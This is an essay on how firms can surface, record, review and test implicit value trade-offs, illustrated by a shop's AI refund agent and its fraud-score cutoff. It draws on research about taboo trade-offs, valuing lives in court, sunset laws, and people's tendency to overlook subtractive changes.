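An auditor who checks only whether procedures were followed can spend decades approving a value nobody chose. An auditor of the laboratories that used the race coefficient in the kidney function formula would have found their arithmetic correct. The auditor would have discovered the problem only by asking who decided that the coefficient should affect how long patients waited for a transplant.

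Questioning every number in a firm would take too long, and most of the answers wouldn't matter. The auditor could start with thresholds that affect many people, or a few people severely, and that have stayed the same while the firm's circumstances changed. For each one, she would ask who set it, which alternatives they compared, how harmful they assumed each kind of mistake would be, and whether those assumptions still hold.

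This kind of audit can also become a ritual. If the auditor requires a name beside every threshold, a manager can sign for sixty of them in an afternoon without thinking about any. The auditor could test a signature by asking the manager roughly how refusals and fraud losses would change if the cutoff moved from 0.2 to 0.3. A manager who has compared the options should have some idea. If she has none, she approved the cutoff without choosing it.

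## Whether and how to make trade-offs explicit and revise them

A manager who can't justify the 0.2 cutoff could compare it with other cutoffs, choose one and write down her reasons. She could also keep it, since sales and finance have tolerated it for years and discussing it openly might leave everyone worse off.

### The case for choosing on purpose

Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, argue that firms must deliberately choose the values of their AI assistants. They write about general-purpose assistants that help staff to draft, plan and brainstorm. Such an assistant has what they call a perspective, a disposition to answer in line with particular social, political, ethical or cultural biases. Their argument has roughly four premises:

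1. Training gives an assistant a perspective, even if the developer never defined one.
2. The perspective affects decisions and working relationships across the firm, partly because people trust automated advice too readily.
3. Unless the firm selects or adjusts the assistant with its own values in mind, it gets a perspective from outside.
4. The firm wants to keep control of its culture and moral norms.

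They conclude that the firm has to be intentional about the assistant's perspective.

The measured differences between models in fairness and attitudes to risk support the first premise. The second has less support, because Broestl and colleagues cite research on individuals who trust machines too much, not on firms whose norms changed. But the example of the shop's refund agent doesn't depend on that premise, because the agent decides claims itself without first influencing an employee. The third premise is sound, but a firm's adjustments may only partly work. In Foster and Rawski's experiment, employees still received about two fifths of the weight even when the prompt demanded profit.

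The fourth premise is the most doubtful because it assumes that the firm has one set of values to keep control of. If Cyert and March were right, sales and finance have different values, and "the firm's values" could in practice mean the values of whoever writes the agent's instructions.

Even if we accept all four premises, the argument only gives firms a reason to examine their trade-offs, so a manager who examines the vendor's default and decides to keep it has made an intentional choice. The argument doesn't show that firms should put a number on each trade-off.

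### Reasons to leave a trade-off unstated

Asking sales and finance to agree on the value of an honest customer could restart the conflict that their truce had settled. This is a good reason not to disturb a working truce, but a weaker one once an agent has replaced the clerks. The clerks' leeway was part of the truce, so the departments may already have lost what they thought they had agreed to. They can also accept a cutoff without agreeing on the reasons for it, especially if it lasts only six months.

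Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of communication, argued in 1984 that deliberately vague language, or "strategic ambiguity", lets members of an organization unite around a goal they interpret differently, and makes change easier. He added that it helps to preserve privileged positions. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a study of a cooperative, found that vague bylaws let members reinterpret the cooperative's goals and make changes it needed to become solvent, but vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis.

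The shop could follow the same division. "We treat customers fairly" can stay vague, since its purpose is to let sales and finance support the same policy. An instruction to the agent is more like a job description. If it is vague, the agent must still pay or refuse each claim, so the choice is left to the model.

Some comparisons also offend people. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, gave 228 people a story about a hospital director. In one version, he had to choose between two boys who needed the same liver, which the researchers called a tragic trade-off. In another, he could spend $1 million to save a boy or use the money for other hospital needs, a taboo trade-off between a life and money. Participants rated the decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

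| | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| One child or another | 4.37 | 3.18 |
| A child or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |

Careful thought made the director look better when he chose between two lives and worse when he weighed a life against money. Even when he saved Johnny, outrage was higher after long thought (3.43) than after a quick decision (1.51). A firm that carefully compares money with something its customers hold sacred may therefore get more blame than one that never makes the comparison.

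Most refund decisions don't involve a taboo trade-off, because they weigh money against money and goodwill. One could arise if a customer says that a pressure cooker burned her. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. Such framing is as useful to a firm that wants to disguise a saving as to one that faces a real conflict between two groups of customers. Both firms make the trade-off whether or not they discuss it.

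### When a written number reaches a court

Carmakers have paid heavily for writing such comparisons down. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer, valued a life at $200,000 in an analysis for General Motors and concluded that preventing all fires from leaking fuel was worth about $2.20 per new car. Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet later used his analysis against the company, saying that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. In 1999 the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later reduced.

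*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes experiments on whether a better analysis would have protected the company. People eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had not spent $40 million on a safer electrical system, which would have prevented ten expected deaths.

| What the company had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No analysis | $1 million |
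| An analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded in compensation | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the road safety regulator's figure | $10 million |
| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved other safety features | $1 million |

When the company valued lives more highly, jurors awarded more, perhaps because they treated the company's figure as a minimum that their penalty had to exceed. In Viscusi's follow-up study, the explanation brought the median award back to where it was with no analysis.

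Viscusi thinks carmakers learned from verdicts like these to stop analyzing safety. General Motors discouraged frank discussion of safety and told officials to avoid the word "defect" before its 2014 recall over faulty ignition switches, which caused at least thirteen deaths. He infers the connection from the sequence of events, so other causes are possible. He proposes legal protection for analyses that follow the government's methods and values.

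Without that protection, writing a trade-off down is risky, but silence did harm too. Ivey's number was far too low. With the $7 million per life that economists were using by the time of the trial, Viscusi calculates a benefit of about $77 per car, so moving the tank was clearly worthwhile. Anyone at General Motors who had checked the memo could have found the mistake. Silence also protects a firm less when an agent makes the decisions, because an opponent who obtains the logs can estimate the weight from them. A shop in that position may be better off if it can show that it considered honest customers.

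### Gaming and forgotten purposes

Customers may exploit a rule once they know it. If the shop announces that it pays claims under 30 dollars without questions, it will receive more claims for 29 dollars. But a firm can make a trade-off explicit internally without publishing it, and customers can discover even an unwritten rule by trial and error. The shop could tell customers which kinds of evidence count, keep the cutoff private, and investigate a few small claims at random.

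An old rule may also serve a useful purpose that nobody remembers. The English writer G. K. Chesterton argued that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should not be allowed to remove it until he can say what it was for. The shop's odd rule against refunds to a second address may once have stopped a gang of fraudsters. Consistent rules also have some value in themselves, since staff and customers can plan around them.

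Taken literally, though, Chesterton's advice protects a rule forever once its reason is lost. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) recounts that Oxford University kept an oath against Henry Symeonis for centuries after people had forgotten what it meant. More archival research might never have justified removing it. A firm in this position can learn more from a careful trial than from searching for the original reason.

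### Recording reasons and setting expiry dates

The easiest precaution is to record a reason and an owner beside each important rule. Chakrabarti's experiment suggests that specific fields work better than free-form notes. The shop's record might read: "Cutoff 0.4. Assumes that a wrongful refusal costs us 40 dollars and a paid fraud 60. We compared 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Reconsider if refused customers return more often than we expect. Owner: head of customer service." A later manager can check each assumption without knowing anyone who helped choose the cutoff. The evidence for naming an owner is indirect. Developers were more likely to delete their own instructions than other people's, which suggests that a rule without an owner tends to stay.

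A record helps only if somebody reads it, and an expiry date can force a reading. American states have used sunset provisions, which end a board or law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, usually after a review, since Colorado adopted them in 1976. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 recent reviews in 11 states, of which 104, or 21 percent, ended in termination. Ohio, which reviews many small committees, accounted for 79 of the terminations. In the other ten states, about 11 percent of reviews ended in termination.

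Renewal often brought changes. In a sample of 15 reviews that Baugus and Bose describe as suggestive, seven boards or laws were renewed with significant changes or recommendations, and five were renewed without them. Maryland, for example, abolished its separate board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and moved the work to a committee under the nursing board.

It is harder to say whether the reviews are worth the work, which can take thousands of hours for each one. One estimate, from the Knee Regulatory Research Center, is that Texas saved $17 for each dollar it spent on reviews. Another, from a Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite, is $27. But Baugus and Bose also report a comparison by Jonathan Waller that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

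Quandt and Jones (2026) estimate in *An Iridescent Sunset* that sunset provisions raised a state's output per person by 59.8 percent. In the Archbridge Institute's summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt gives 27 percent and says the effect shrinks when he leaves out poorly matched states. Both figures are implausibly large for a review procedure. His other observations are more useful to a firm. The gains taper off after about five years, which he attributes to early reviews clearing a backlog, and they seem to depend on a real threat that the rule will lapse. In Tennessee, for example, administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*.

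Expiry dates can be an effective way to end things. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary laws he studied from Israel's parliament did expire, but his findings cast doubt on the idea that such laws lead to better regulation.

Legal scholar Jacob Gersen notes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, but that this matters a great deal because passing a law takes so much effort. The shop likewise has to choose carefully what its agent does if nobody renews the cutoff. An expired law stops applying, but the agent must still do something with the next claim. If it keeps using 0.2, the expiry date is only a reminder, and if it pays everyone, one forgotten meeting could be expensive. A sensible compromise is to send doubtful claims to a clerk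 until a manager renews or changes the number. The extra work would give the manager a reason to decide, and a person would judge those claims in the meantime.

### Looking for things to remove

Managers who review a rule may overlook the option of deleting it. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), by the psychologist Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, reports eight experiments on this tendency. In one, described in Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 197 people had to stabilize a Lego roof that rested on a single corner block. They earned a dollar for solving the problem and paid 10 cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the wide pillar below. Of the 99 people told that removing pieces was free, 60 did this, compared with 40 of the 98 who weren't told.

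The reminder gave people no new information. In the University of Virginia interview *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, Adams explains that when the researchers asked, both groups knew that removing blocks was free. The set-up may have exaggerated the effect, however. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* points out that a figure in front of the tower drew attention to a side where people could only add blocks. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* found that the tendency varies.

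Asking a language model to tidy the instructions may not help. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger preference for adding in GPT-4 and GPT-4o than in people. When removing was the more efficient solution, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. Both models are old, so current ones may behave differently. The Lego result suggests directly asking whoever reviews the instructions which lines the shop could delete.

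The shop can then test a deletion on some of its claims. Suppose it suspends "refuse second claims within 90 days" for a random tenth of customers, investigates the claims that line would have refused, and stops the trial if losses reach a set limit. If none of the first 300 claims is fraudulent, the line probably prevents little fraud. But the trial can't rule out rare fraud, because a true fraud rate of 1 percent would still produce no frauds in 300 claims about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A trial in June would also make the line look useless if it exists because of a gang that appears every December.

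### Escalation and side-by-side trials

Some conflicts between values are too unusual to write rules for in advance, so the agent should pass them to a person. Since a confidence score can miss these cases, the shop could list the conflicts it cares about, such as a high fraud score for a customer of ten years, or a claim that mentions an injury. Xu and Wu's coding agents reported conflicts in every run once they were instructed to, but those conflicts were between a file and the code, which are easier to recognize than conflicts between values.

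Broestl and colleagues describe three kinds of assistant that could help the clerk with these cases. A supportive assistant reinforces the firm's stated mission, but would repeat any flaw in it. An adversarial one challenges how people apply the firm's values, though staff may stop raising objections themselves. A diverse one presents the views of several groups, but may slow decisions and make it unclear who is responsible for them. They recommend the diverse kind where stakes are high and values legitimately differ, so it suits the escalated claims best. An adversarial assistant would be more useful to the manager when the cutoff comes up for renewal. Broestl and colleagues base their recommendations on argument rather than trials in firms.

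The shop can test a different cutoff by running it alongside the current one. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, ran a similar trial comparing ways of writing to customers in debt. The Policymaker's *Driving regulatory reform* reports that people understood harsh messages less well and were less willing to contact their supplier after reading them. A supplier may therefore not have to choose between kindness and recovering money, because customers who never call can't agree to a repayment plan.

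Suppose that 500 claims in three months score between 0.2 and 0.4. The shop investigates all of them, but pays a random half and refuses the rest. If 30 percent are fraudulent, the 250 paid claims include 75 frauds, which cost 4,500 dollars, and 175 honest claims. The shop has spent about 26 dollars (4,500 / 175) for each honest customer it did not turn away. It may recover that money if refused honest customers go on to buy much less than paid ones. If they don't, management still has to decide whether treating an honest person fairly is worth 26 dollars. The trial pays some customers and refuses others like them, so the shop should pay the honest ones it refused as soon as it has the results.

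### Which trade-offs deserve a decision

No firm can do all this for every setting. A rough test is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent:

q × N × h × T > C

Here q is the probability that the current setting is wrong, N is the number of cases a year that a better setting would decide differently, h is the average loss in each of those cases, T is the number of years the setting would otherwise last, and C is the cost of a proper decision.

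The 0.2 cutoff is clearly worth reviewing. At the rate in the trial, about 2,000 claims a year fall between 0.2 and 0.4, of which 1,400 are honest. If a wrongful refusal really costs 40 dollars, refusing all these claims costs 56,000 dollars a year, while paying them all costs 36,000 in fraud. The difference is 20,000 dollars a year, or 10 dollars per claim. With an even chance that 0.2 is wrong and two years before anyone would otherwise notice, the expected loss is also 20,000 dollars, compared with 5,000 dollars of staff time for a review.

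An average can hide a few severe harms, so management should also decide any trade-off that could seriously hurt someone or that the shop couldn't put right later, however few cases it affects. The volumes below are illustrative.

| Trade-off | Volume | Harm if the setting is wrong | Can the shop put it right? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud cutoff | 2,000 claims a year | About 10 dollars each | Partly, if it keeps records | Management |
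| Claims that mention an injury | 10 a year | Possibly severe | Often not | Management sets the rule, and a person handles each claim |
| Barring customers after two refusals | 50 a year | A false accusation and a lost customer | Rarely | Management |
| How long to wait for a missing photograph | 1,000 a year | A delay or an extra message | Yes, by reopening the claim | Head of customer service |
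| Length and formality of replies | Every claim | Almost none | Yes | Nobody, so the default stands |

The manager who decides the cutoff must have authority over both sales and finance, or the decision will just reflect the priorities of whichever department made it. The defaults need only a line each in a list, so that staff can find them if complaints begin.

The test depends on the accuracy of its estimates, and a shop that has never counted wrongful refusals will probably set h too low. Investigating 50 randomly chosen refusals would take a few days and give it a first estimate. The answer also depends on who applies the test. A default that costs one shop 200 dollars a year is too minor to justify a meeting there, but if 5,000 shops use the same agent, the vendor's choice of default involves a million dollars a year.
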